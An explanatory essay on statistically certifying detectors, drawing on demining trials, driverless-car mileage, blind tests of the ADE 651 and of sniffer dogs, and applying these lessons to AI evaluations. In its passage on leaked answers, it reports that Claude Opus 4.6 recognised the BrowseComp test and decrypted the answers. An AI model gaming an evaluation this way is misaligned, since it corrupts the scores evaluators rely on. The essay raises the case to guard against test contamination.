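The evaluator also has to estimate the correlation, and a trial with no misses gives no information about it. Misses by an earlier version of the filter might provide some. Without such data, the cautious choice is to count each template as one case, which leaves 20 cases and a bound of 14%. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only approximate for trials with very few misses, and the difference between 1.7% and 1.8% means little.

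### Retrying until the system passes

A system with a miss rate of exactly 5% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing the 59-target test. If its developers can keep repeating the test with new targets, it has a 39% chance of passing within ten attempts. A certificate based only on the successful attempt would still show 95% confidence.

Smaller adjustments also raise the chance of approving a bad system. Suppose a system misses one target out of 59, and the testers add 34 more because one miss in 93 would also be a pass. Allowing this extension raises the chance of approving a system with a 5% miss rate from about 5% to 7.5%. Testing twenty versions of an AI model and submitting the best one is also a form of retrying, even though each version takes the test only once.

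Testers can allow for repeated attempts if they plan them in advance. With five attempts, each at 99% confidence, the chance of approving a bad system stays below 5%, but each attempt requires detecting 90 targets without a miss instead of 59. The certificate should report every attempt, including any that the developers abandoned.

A system that is repaired after failing a test still needs a full trial, even if its developers object that the repair means the next test is not a retry. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might make the software, so the old version's hits do not automatically count for the new one.

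Repair also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times that average.

### From aircraft software to driverless cars

Software engineers reached similar conclusions about testing decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered aircraft software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure, and testers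 running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, though it notes that very high reliability is difficult to show this way.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-miss rule to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

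Kalra and Paddock also calculated the risk that a good system would fail the test. If driverless cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the company would have to drive them about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating an improvement. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, and that they would also need other methods, such as simulation, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

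Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the smaller distance: it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

These miles are informative because injuries are much more common than deaths and the improvement is far larger than 20%. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, against a human rate of 21. Even the pessimistic end of the estimate is therefore about a seventh of the human rate. (Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could rise.)

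The evidence about deaths is weaker. The bound of 2.9 also covers fatal crashes, which are part of the same category, but it is higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Waymo counts vehicles in crashes and Kalra and Paddock count people killed. Still, the number of serious crashes alone is not enough to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

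Researchers outside the company have also found fewer crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, to allow a fair comparison with police records of human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site, puts the count at 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The federal data contained no fatal crashes in that period, but 50 million miles without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the average rate for human drivers.

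Other companies publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Waymo's results also apply to particular places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

The mileage has two further limitations as evidence for a certificate. The miles accumulated over several years, while Waymo approves each software release separately, so crediting all of them to the newest release assumes that no update made the cars worse. Crashes per mile also measure how the whole car performs in traffic. If the perception system misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, no crash is recorded.

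### What prior evidence can save

A certifier usually knows something about a system before the trial, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The certifier starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and updates it with the trial results. This gives the probability that the miss rate is below the limit. Classical confidence instead describes how rarely a system with a miss rate at the limit would do as well in the trial.

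A prior that treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely reduces the 59 targets only to 58. A prior equivalent to 500 earlier targets without a miss would reduce the 748 targets for 99.6% to 248, but a certifier who adopts it is already about 87% sure that the system meets the standard. This is a sensible use of old data if those 500 targets came from a real trial of the same detector in similar soil, but if they only express the manufacturer's confidence, the certificate will rest largely on that confidence.

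Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit for software that runs continuously. Under a prior that represents complete ignorance, software that has run for some period without failure has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the software is that reliable.

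They also asked how far a good development process could justify such a belief. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the engineer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones.

Choosing a complete prior is awkward, because few people could say how likely a miss rate of 0.13% is compared with 0.14%. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The certifier makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.1%". The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. It puts the 80% exactly at 0.1%, the worst value the statement allows, and the other 20% just above the limit, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n targets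 without a miss, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the certifier's initial degree of belief (here 80%), ε is the miss rate in the statement (0.1%) and b is the limit (0.4%).

To reach a probability of 95%, this certifier needs 519 targets without a miss. Someone who was 90% sure at the start needs only 249, and someone who was 50% sure needs 980, which is more than the 748 that the classical rule requires. The method can therefore reduce the number of targets a certifier needs if the earlier evidence is good, but it cannot correct a prior based on the wrong soil or an outdated version of the software.

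### Error bars in AI evaluations

People who evaluate AI models often report a score with a standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between samples of test cases. They commonly turn this into a bound by assuming that the score follows a bell curve. This method works well for a model that answers about half of a thousand questions correctly, but poorly for rare misses. With 3 misses in 50 trials, it gives an upper bound of 11.5% on the miss rate, while the exact bound is 14.8%. With no misses, the standard error is zero, so the method implies that the system is perfect. The exact bound avoids both errors and takes no more work.

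Language models add another complication because they can give different answers to the same request. An evaluator who sends one dangerous request a hundred times learns how reliably the model handles that request, but little about other requests. The hundred runs form a single group in the formula for effective sample size, and their results are probably highly correlated.

The grading can also be wrong. Demining testers usually know where they buried a mine, but an evaluator may use a second AI model to decide whether an answer was dangerous. If that grader detects only 80% of the misses, a filter that misses 0.4% of requests will appear to miss 0.32%, so the evaluator needs 935 clean cases instead of 748 to support the same claim. The evaluator can measure the grader's own miss rate by having people check a sample of the answers it passed, but that sample has to be large enough to contain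 some errors.

### Where cheap tests help

Butler and Finelli identified one kind of software that can be tested for very high reliability, which receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. They took the same limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. For a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is over a million years. For a program that handles one input a day, it is 1.3 years, and for one input a month, 16 days. They warned that slower systems often take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers may take longer than producing them.

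A request filter has a similar advantage, because few of the requests it normally receives are dangerous, but testers can send it only dangerous ones. The filter described above had to keep its miss rate below about 0.027%, and showing this takes about 11,000 dangerous requests without a miss. At ten requests a second, the test would last 18 minutes. The evaluator could also run a fairer test that uses about 71,000 requests, more than the number of targets any demining organisation could bury, and allows up to 12 misses. A filter with half the permitted miss rate would pass this test 82% of the time, and the test would take about two hours.

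The slowest part is writing requests different enough to count as independent. If a person needs ten minutes to write and check each one, 11,000 requests will take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work. A program can write them faster, but its requests may repeat the same few ideas, which would keep the effective sample size small.

Other AI systems gain less. Software that looks for mines in drone photographs can process thousands of images in an hour, but someone still has to place the mines and fly the drone. Ten photographs of the same mine are correlated, so they count as fewer than ten independent trials. The main saving comes when developers change the software, because they can rerun it on the stored images overnight, whereas deminers with a new detector would have to search the test ground again.

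## Choosing the test targets and conditions

A confidence bound applies only to the population from which the testers drew their targets, so finding 59 of 59 mines in dry sand is no evidence of how well a detector works in wet clay. Adding a few clay targets hardly helps, because if six of the 59 mines lay in clay and the detector found them all, its miss rate in clay could still be as high as 39%. Before burying any targets, testers therefore have to decide which soils, mines and depths the certificate will cover.

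### Test lanes in the CEN agreement

CWA 14747, the 2003 CEN agreement that sets the detection halo, also specifies test lanes 1.5 to 2 metres wide, with soil at least half a metre deep. Testers bury targets only in the central metre, so that the ground outside the lane does not affect the detector. The soil should represent the area that deminers will clear and, where possible, be the local soil in which mines are hardest to detect. Testers remove all the metal they can find but leave magnetic stones in place.

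The targets include disarmed mines of the local types, or copies of them, and a set of standard targets, which are small pieces of metal in plastic cylinders. One of the hardest to detect is a steel ball 3.2 millimetres across, and the easiest combines a pin, a tube, a spring and a ball. The standard depths, measured to the top of the target, are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres. Testers may add 13 centimetres, which IMAS gave as a guide for clearance depth, and 30 centimetres for large anti-tank mines. They mix types and depths at random along the lane and keep targets at least 50 centimetres apart. Gaal found this spacing too close for some small targets, which detectors could not pick out within 70 centimetres of a mine with a lot of metal.

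CEN requires at least seven identical targets at any one depth and at least 28 targets in each soil. Finding seven out of seven supports a POD of only 65%. If six operators each search the lane twice, as CEN recommends, they have 84 chances to find those seven mines, but always in the same seven patches of soil. All 12 passes may miss a mine in an unusually difficult patch. If the lane has no such patch, even 84 detections are little evidence that operators would find a mine in one.

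The basic lanes are also easier than most minefields. They are flat and free of scrap, with short vegetation or none, and the mines lie level. CEN lists thicker vegetation, rough ground, tilted mines, closely spaced mines and metal scrap as conditions for additional tests, so a certificate that relies on the basic test alone cannot cover them.

The agreement's present status is unclear. Borry writes in *CEN Workshop Agreements for Test and Evaluation of Humanitarian Demining Equipment* that the IMAS on test and evaluation incorporated it. GICHD (2009) describes the CEN agreements as supporting IMAS on matters it does not address. The British national catalogue lists CEN's *Humanitarian mine action. Test and evaluation. Metal detectors* (2003) as current, but the Estonian one lists it as withdrawn, along with a 2008 CEN companion on soils. Testers can still use the method, but they should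 ask the national authority whether it accepts the 2003 edition.

### Four trials in Germany and Croatia

Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing organised four trials to find out whether the CEN procedure works in practice. Two took place at an army test site in Oberjettenberg, Germany, and two in Benkovac, Croatia.

| | Oberjettenberg, May 2003 | Benkovac, July 2003 | Oberjettenberg, November 2003 | Benkovac, May 2005 |
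|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Area of each lane | 20 m² | 30 m² | 20 m² | 29 m² |
| Soils | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Detector models | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Operators | 8 soldiers | 8 current or former deminers | 8 soldiers | 4 deminers |
| Targets per lane | 24–28 | 32 | 22–28 | 30 |
| Target types per lane | 12–15 | 10 | 11–14 | 2 |

The detectors came from four European manufacturers, who agreed to take part if the models remained anonymous. Gaal labels the models U, W, X, Y and Z.

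In the first trial, two of the four models found clearly more targets than the other two. But Gaal could not compare the soils, because the testers had to use targets already in the ground, and each lane held different ones at different depths. A low score in a lane could have come from its soil or its targets.

At Benkovac in July 2003, the testers buried the same 32 targets at the same depths in each lane, which revealed a weakness in detector Y. It performed about as well as the others in clay from Sisak but had serious difficulty in two bauxite-rich soils, from Obrovac and from Benkovac itself. One of the targets was the PMA-2, a small anti-personnel mine with little metal. In the Obrovac soil, the other three detectors found about half of the PMA-2s at a depth of 7 centimetres, while Y found fewer than half at any depth. Certifying Y on the Sisak clay alone would have endangered deminers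 in Obrovac.

An easy target can hide the effect of a difficult soil. In November 2003, one lane at Oberjettenberg contained sand mixed with magnetite, a strongly magnetic mineral. The hit ratio was lower there than in the two other lanes with the same targets. But even in the magnetite lane, all the detectors found nearly every PMN, a mine with much more metal, down to 20 centimetres.

For the 2005 trial, the testers cut the number of target types to two and buried five of each type at each of three depths. In the Obrovac soil, operators using detector U found every PMA-2 mine just below the surface and none at 10 centimetres. U's hit ratio for this mine therefore depended heavily on how many the testers had buried at each depth, and could have ranged from zero to 100%.

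In 2005, the letter Y stood for a new model. When operators knew where the mines were, it could detect a PMA-2 in the Obrovac soil at an average depth of 10 centimetres, compared with 7.4 for U. The old model's poor results would have been a bad guide to the new one.

Testers can also sort soils by the wrong property. Magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a soil becomes magnetic in a magnetic field. A soil disturbs a detector mainly through how much its susceptibility changes with the frequency of the field. CEN classifies soils by the susceptibility itself, which makes the Obrovac and Benkovac soils "moderate" and the magnetite lane "very severe". But the change with frequency was about four to six times as large in the two "moderate" soils as in the magnetite. CEN warns that a soil with a lower susceptibility reading can affect a detector more.

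### Balancing detectors, operators and lanes

A trial can include suitable conditions and still mislead if the testers combine them badly. In Mozambique in 2004, teams of deminers using a standard metal detector procedure took 55 minutes per square metre in lanes where the testers had scattered metal fragments and 18 minutes in lanes without added fragments. However, one team cleared the lanes with fragments and a different team cleared the others. The fragments surely slowed the work, but Gaal could not separate their effect from the difference between the teams, a problem statisticians call confounding.

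One remedy is to run every combination of detector, operator, lane and time slot. With four of each, that would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs, where a run is one operator's pass through one lane with one detector. Gaal's alternative needs only 16 runs. In the table, A to D are operators, and the number beside each letter is the time slot. All four operators work in every slot.

| Detector | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 |
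|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | A (1) | B (4) | D (2) | C (3) |
| Beta | C (2) | D (3) | B (1) | A (4) |
| Gamma | D (4) | C (1) | A (3) | B (2) |
| Delta | B (3) | A (2) | C (4) | D (1) |

This arrangement is called a Graeco-Latin square. The testers use each detector exactly once in each lane, with each operator and in each time slot. If lane 3 is difficult, operator B is careless or everyone is tired by the fourth slot, that affects each detector once, so the testers can compare the detectors' averages fairly. At two time slots a day, the square takes two days, while testing every combination would take 32.

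This saving makes the results harder to interpret. Within lane 1, only operator A used alpha and only operator C used beta, so comparing the two detectors in that lane also compares the two operators. The square also assumes that the effects add up, so that a difficult lane lowers every detector's score by the same amount. That assumption was false for detector Y, which did badly only in certain soils. A square with one lane of each soil would give Y a single run in each, and the testers could not tell whether the soil or the operator caused a bad result.

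The researchers reduced this problem with each trial. In May 2003, only two operators used any given detector in a given lane. In July, the testers swapped operators between lanes with the same soil, which raised the number to four. In 2005, every operator used every detector in both soils. This took 32 runs, but it allowed a fair comparison of the detectors in each soil.

Losing even one run makes comparisons from a four-by-four square less reliable. Suppose rain cancels operator D's run with delta in lane 4. If every detector finds 60% of the targets in lane 4 and 90% elsewhere, the other three will average 82.5%, while delta will average 90% because it wasn't tested in the hard lane. A statistician can correct for this by estimating the missing result from the other 15. But a full square has only three degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating random variation,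 and losing a run leaves two. If the random variation stays the same, the confidence interval for the difference between delta and any other detector becomes about 75% wider. It is usually better to keep a spare day for repeating lost runs.

The trials lost whole lanes to contamination. At Benkovac in July 2003, one lane contained so much stray metal that the testers gave up clearing it and moved its runs to another lane with the same soil. This kept the runs balanced across detectors and operators, but the trial covered fewer burial spots. In November, testers abandoned a contaminated lane at Oberjettenberg. The other lanes remained balanced because every operator was due to use each type of detector in every lane.

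Such a square is useful when people work with the software. A radiologist who has read an X-ray with one program may remember it when reading it with another. Evaluators could divide the X-rays into four sets and rotate four programs, four groups of radiologists and four reading sessions as in the table. They rarely need such a square for software that runs without a person, because they can run every version on every case.

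### Copies of mines and synthetic test cases

Real mines are dangerous and sometimes scarce, so testers often use copies. CEN requires a copy's metal parts to have the same electromagnetic properties, position and orientation as those in the armed mine. The copy's shape and volume should also be similar, because in some soils a detector responds to the soil the mine displaces. A perfect copy of a new mine may be too easy to detect if the metal in real mines has rusted. To represent the worst case, CEN suggests altering or removing the parts that rust.

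In 2005, the testers did not have enough PMA-2 mines for all their measurements, so they buried real ones in the Obrovac soil and copies in the Sisak clay. To compare the two, they moved a mine and a copy past the detector in air, in either order, and recorded the greatest distance at which the operator heard a clear signal. Each of four operators did this with each of four detectors, giving 16 pairs of measurements. On average, operators could detect the real mine from 9.4 millimetres further away than the copy, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 6.6 millimetres.

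A difference of less than a centimetre matters near the limit of a detector's range. Suppose a detector can find the real mine down to an average depth of 8 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. At a depth of 7 centimetres, it would find about 84% of the real mines. If its range for the copy is 9.4 millimetres shorter, it would find only 52% of the copies. Gaal therefore concluded that the testers could not compare the two soils by measuring real mines in one and copies in the other. They also could not correct the copy's results by adding 9.4 millimetres, because the true difference in air could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 millimetres, and might be different in soil.

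Some evidence suggests that the difference mattered in soil too. In the Sisak clay, the testers measured each detector's range with copies at known positions, then ran a blind trial with real mines. For two of the four detectors, the depth at which operators found half the mines was greater than the range measured with copies, even though the blind trial should have been harder. Gaal considers the copy the most important likely cause, though errors in burial depth or local differences in soil may have contributed.

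This copy was harder to detect than the real mine, so using it to certify a detector would probably overstate the miss rate, which is safer than understating it. An imitation can also be too easy to detect. Imitating soil can cause problems too. The testers at Oberjettenberg covered one lane with blast-furnace slag to imitate magnetic soil, but the slag contained metal fragments, some of which gave stronger signals than the targets beside them, so operators missed targets for a reason unrelated to magnetic soil.

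AI evaluators face the same problem when they use synthetic or staged cases. A dummy on a test track may move more stiffly than a pedestrian. An artificial tumour on an X-ray may have an edge that software learns to recognise. An evaluator may write dangerous requests more directly than a person trying to hide their purpose would. The system may detect these imitations more or less easily than the real thing, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the imitations alone.

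A paired test like the one used for the PMA-2 can show whether imitation requests are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose a company has 200 real dangerous requests, and testers write an imitation of each with the same subject, language and length. The request filter blocks both members of 180 pairs, misses both in four, misses only the real request in 14, and misses only the imitation in two. Its miss rate is 9% on the real requests and 3% on the imitations. If the two kinds were equally hard to catch, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. A certificate based on the imitations would therefore understate the filter's miss rate on real requests by a factor of three.

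The real requests must not come from the filter's own records of what it blocked, because the filter would have a miss rate of zero on those. The company could use reports from users, or have people read a random sample of messages. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, finding 200 examples by random reading would require reading about 20 million messages. A company may therefore have only enough real cases to check its synthetic ones.

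### Comparing systems and certifying one

A trial that ranks detectors needs different targets from one that certifies a detector. CEN distinguishes a "consumer report", which tests equipment in a standard way for general interest, from an "acceptance trial", which tests it against one customer's requirements. Most published trials are meant to find the best detector for a range of conditions. Gaal calls these comparative trials, and they fit neither of CEN's categories well.

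To compare detectors, testers should bury many targets at depths where the detectors find about half of them. Suppose two detectors can detect a certain mine down to average depths of 8 and 9 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. At 8.5 centimetres, they will find 31% and 69% of the mines, and testing each detector on about 25 targets gives an 80% chance of showing that they differ. At 5 centimetres, both will find more than 99.8%, and the testers would need several thousand targets for the same chance. Gaal therefore advises leaving out targets that every detector finds or that none can find.

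A trial that uses only mines near the limit of a detector's range can greatly overstate how often it misses in the field. Suppose 90% of the mines in a region lie near the surface, where the detector misses 0.1% of them, and 10% lie near the limit of its range, where it misses 30%. Its overall miss rate is about 3%, but a trial with only the deep mines would give 30%. Leaving out mines that no detector can find makes the miss rate too low. If those mines lie within the required depth, a certificate has to count them as misses.

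The first Oberjettenberg trial was deliberately difficult. Its target depths did not represent a typical minefield, and the hit ratios were much lower than many experts expected. Gaal also blames short training, time pressure and the absence of danger, and points out that there would be many more demining accidents if deminers performed this badly at work. *South-East Europe Interim Report Field Trial Croatia* (Guelle, Gaal and colleagues, 2007) assessed commercial detectors at Benkovac, partly to compare results in different soils. A buyer can use such results to choose between detectors, but these hit ratios also do not measure the share of mines that deminers find in Croatia.

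Gaal argues that no trial can measure how many mines deminers miss in practice, and that investigating accidents on cleared land gives a better, though still rough, estimate. Accident records are a valuable check on a trial, but they only become available after people have started using the land. A low number of accidents may also mean only that the land held few mines or that few people walked on it. A certifier still needs a trial to keep a bad detector out of use, and should limit any claim about how rarely the detector misses to the conditions of that trial.

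Many AI benchmarks are hard for the same reason as the first Oberjettenberg trial. If every model scores 99%, the benchmark cannot rank them, so its makers choose harder questions. A model that then scores 40% may still answer nearly all the questions its users ask. A high score on hard questions alone is also not enough for a certificate, because the system may still make occasional mistakes on easy ones. Gaal recommends including shallow targets for a similar reason, noting that an unstable detector may miss some mines even at the surface.

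Evaluations that focus on worst cases need even more care. Suppose filters A and B each miss 5% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent. If testers build a test set from requests that A missed, A will block none of them and B will block about 95%. The filters are equally good, but the set makes B look far better. Neither result measures a filter's miss rate on ordinary dangerous requests. The set is still useful for finding weaknesses and checking that a developer has fixed them.

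A worst-case test can support a certificate if the certificate is about attackers. The evaluator would then recruit people with a stated level of skill, give each a stated amount of time, and count how many get a dangerous answer. The bound would apply only to attackers like those people.

### Building a test set for an AI system

The following procedure applies these lessons to software that detects pedestrians for a driverless car.

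1. List the conditions that might change the miss rate. These could include light, weather, the pedestrian's size and posture, and whether a parked car hides part of the body. Accident reports and misses by earlier versions are good places to look. For each condition, estimate what share of the pedestrians the car will meet fall under it.

2. Decide which conditions will be strata, meaning groups that each have their own quota of targets. A condition should be a stratum if the system might do much worse under it or if the certificate will make a separate claim about it. Leave the rest, such as clothing and street layout, to random selection from the places where the car will drive. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and four types of pedestrian would already make 36 combinations. At 59 pedestrians each, that is 2,124, so the evaluator may have to merge some combinations or certify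 the car for fewer conditions.

3. Set the number of targets in each stratum. Suppose the evaluator chooses six strata and wants to claim a POD of at least 95% in every one. Each stratum then needs at least 59 pedestrians without a miss. The certificate as a whole keeps its 95% confidence, because a system that is too weak in any one stratum has at most about a 5% chance of passing there. But a good system has six chances to fail. One that finds 99.5% of pedestrians in every stratum would pass all six tests only 17% of the time. With 181 pedestrians in each stratum and up to four misses allowed, it would pass about 99% of the time, at a cost of 1,086 pedestrians in total.

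4. Fill the strata with recordings of real pedestrians where possible. Label every staged or synthetic case, and compare a sample of them with matching real ones. If the system finds the synthetic cases more easily, do not count them towards the quota.

5. Record what the test left out and how often the car will encounter it. Suppose the test contains no snow, and 2% of the pedestrians the car meets will be in snow. The system might miss all of them. Even if its miss rate elsewhere is at most 0.4%, the overall miss rate could be as high as 2.4%. The evaluator must then either test in snow or exclude it from the certificate, and the operator must keep the car off the road when it snows.

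## Keeping the test blind

An operator who knows where the targets are may find them without a working detector, even without meaning to cheat. A blind trial hides the target positions from the operator. A double-blind trial also hides them from everyone in contact with the operator, because an observer who knows the answer can reveal it by slowing down or looking relieved.

### The double-blind test of the ADE 651

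The ADE 651 was an antenna that swung freely on a handle. Its seller, Jim McCormick, claimed it could detect tiny amounts of explosive from a great distance through any obstacle. In 2010, Belgium's Royal Military Academy tested a version that supposedly detected explosives and drugs. In *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action*, Yvinec describes the protocol, which needs an operator, a sample provider and a handler who goes between them.

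1. The operator, who must know how to use the device, checks beforehand that it responds to the quantity in the test. The testers choose a place where it gives no unwanted alarms.
2. The sample provider decides at random whether the next sample will contain the substance or something harmless, and hides the contents in an opaque bag. The sample provider has no contact with the operator.
3. The handler carries the bag to an agreed spot without knowing what it contains.
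4. The operator uses the device, with no time limit, and tells the handler whether the substance is there.
5. The handler passes the answer to the sample provider, who compares it with the contents.

After the check in step 1, the seller cannot blame a failure on the quantity or the location. The choice in step 2 is random because an operator who knew that exactly half the samples held the substance could keep a running count to help guess the last few.

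The Academy used 66 samples, each with an even chance of containing 7 to 10 grams of cannabis. Of these, 26 contained cannabis and 40 contained small pieces of paper.

| | Cannabis in the bag | Paper in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator reported drugs** | 10 | 14 |
| **Operator reported no drugs** | 16 | 26 |

The operator reported drugs for 38% of the cannabis samples and 35% of the paper ones, so the device's indications barely depended on the contents. The operator was right 36 times out of 66 (55%), but would have been right 40 times by always answering "no drugs".

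Sixty-six samples were more than enough to reject the device. A detector with a POD of 90% would find ten or fewer of 26 targets only about once in five billion trials. The 95% upper bound on the device's POD was about 56%, even in conditions chosen to suit it. The Academy's test led to testimony at McCormick's 2013 trial, where he was convicted of fraud and sentenced to ten years in prison.

The trial was too small to rule out a weak effect. The difference between the rates for cannabis and paper was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −20 to +27. The trial also could not have certified a good detector, because even finding all 26 samples would have supported a POD of only 89%. Yvinec recommends this kind of trial as an entry test that a device must pass before anyone pays for a full trial.

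Yvinec also noticed that the operator walked along one side of a square around the bag, took a reading, then walked along another side to confirm it. If the readings disagreed, the operator tried more sides. The final answer almost always matched the first reading. Yvinec suspects that the operator may have unconsciously decided after the first side and then looked for confirmation. Repeated readings by one person should therefore not count as independent evidence. A radiologist who sees the software's mark before studying an X-ray may form a first impression in the same way.

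In an AI evaluation, the developers, like the operator, should not know the answers, because they could use them to adjust the system. A separate team should choose the cases and hold the correct answers, and the developers should fix the software version and threshold before the test. A script can do the handler's job of delivering cases and collecting outputs, as long as file names and the order of cases do not reveal the answers.

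### Explosive-detection dogs at three American sites

A dog can respond to its handler's behaviour as well as to a smell, so testing a dog needs particular care. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tested 56 working dog-and-handler teams at an office building, a university and a prison in the United States. Over two days at each site, the teams searched rooms, parcels, luggage and vehicles for six explosives. Some searches followed the American certification standard ANSI/ASB 092, while others imitated real operations more closely.

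To meet the standard, a team must alert to at least 90% of the targets and give false alerts on fewer than 10% of the blanks and distractors (harmless items with a smell). None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met it. The best team found 88% of the targets with a false alert rate of 6%. Only eight teams found 70% or more, and the averages at the three sites were 41%, 62% and 44%.

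Bad luck cannot explain this. The standard's searches gave each team an average of about 18 targets. A team with a true POD of 95% would find at least 17 of 18 in 77% of trials, so most teams that good would have met the 90% requirement.

Unfamiliar conditions explain some of the misses. Handlers struggle to obtain four of the six explosives for training. At one site, many handlers said their dogs did not normally practise with closed parcels. The teams there found one explosive in taped boxes only 5% of the time on the first day, but 67% on the second. The first-day result still matters for safety, since someone who posts a bomb will probably close the parcel.

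The trial was single-blind. Two evaluators watched each search knowing where the targets were, and after every alert they told the team whether it was correct. Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have unintentionally given the handlers clues, which the handlers could have passed to the dogs. Such clues would usually raise the hit ratio, so they cast little doubt on the finding that every team failed, though they would have cast much more on a pass. A certifier who can run only some trials double-blind should choose the trials that decide whether to issue a certificate.

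The dogs gave the most false alerts on permanent markers and anti-static bags. Trainers often label containers of explosives with these markers and store explosives in these bags, so some dogs may have learned to look for the equipment as well as the explosive. In this trial, the testers had packed the explosives in anti-static bags too, so a dog could have scored hits by finding the bags. The testers exposed this problem by putting empty bags among the distractors. A blank should have the same packaging as a target and carry the scent of the person who placed it, so that the two differ only in the substance.

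### Old scent and leaked answers

Outdoors, the ground can reveal where a target is. Smith's *Using animals as detectors* requires training targets to be free of human scent and the training minefield to be in place for at least a month, preferably three. Smith also sends a second dog over the same land in a different search pattern so that it does not follow the first.

Reusing test ground can distort the results. When testers move a mine, traces of explosive can remain at its old position, and earlier animals and handlers leave scent where they stopped. If the testers put the next mine in the same place, a rat can score a hit by following the old scent. If they put it elsewhere, the rat may give a false alarm at the old position.

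Smith calls the use of mine-detecting rats "a scam" and says their promoters will not do what is needed to prove them reliable. GICHD's *Mine Detection Rats* (2016) took them more seriously and examined the efficiency of programmes in Angola, Mozambique and Cambodia run by APOPO, which trains the rats. A blind trial on fresh ground would be better evidence than either opinion. Cambodia's mine action centre took one of the necessary precautions by giving each of 14 rats a separate area with six mines. All 14 passed, but six finds out of six support a POD of only 61% for any one rat.

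AI tests become contaminated when their answers reach the model. This can happen during training, if the developer collects web pages that contain the test, or during the test itself. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a model may find them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A high score on those questions doesn't measure the skill BrowseComp is meant to test, because the model can get it by finding the answers ready-made.

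Evaluators should remove leaked cases and recalculate the upper bound on the miss rate, though finding out which cases leaked is harder than either step. If a filter blocked all 300 dangerous requests in a test but 60 had leaked, the remaining 240 support a bound of 1.2% instead of 1.0%.

### Deminers who know they are safe

Operators who do not know where the targets are still know they are in a trial. Gaal blames low hit ratios partly on time pressure, short training and the absence of danger. Operators had about a day to learn each detector, whereas professional deminers usually train for at least a week on a new model.

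Gaal and colleagues tried to reduce these effects over the four metal-detector trials in Germany and Croatia. Operators averaged eight runs a day in the first two trials, four to six in the third and at most two in the last. Both Croatian trials used professional deminers. Each operator also switched between fewer detectors in the later trials, and the testers introduced protective equipment and supervision by a section leader to make operators pay more attention.

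The later trial at each site produced higher detection rates than the earlier one, especially for shallow mines, because the operators marked positions more precisely. Differences between operators became smaller and differences between detectors clearer. Gaal found no significant differences between operators in the last trial, but with only four operators, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

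It is unclear which change helped most, because the testers made several at once and also changed some of the targets and detectors. Gaal recommends as much training as possible but did not measure its effect. It is still sensible to follow the advice to choose deminers at random from those who will use the detector, limit them to three or four runs a day in 30-metre lanes, and have someone available to correct their mistakes.

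### Gaal's case against secret tests

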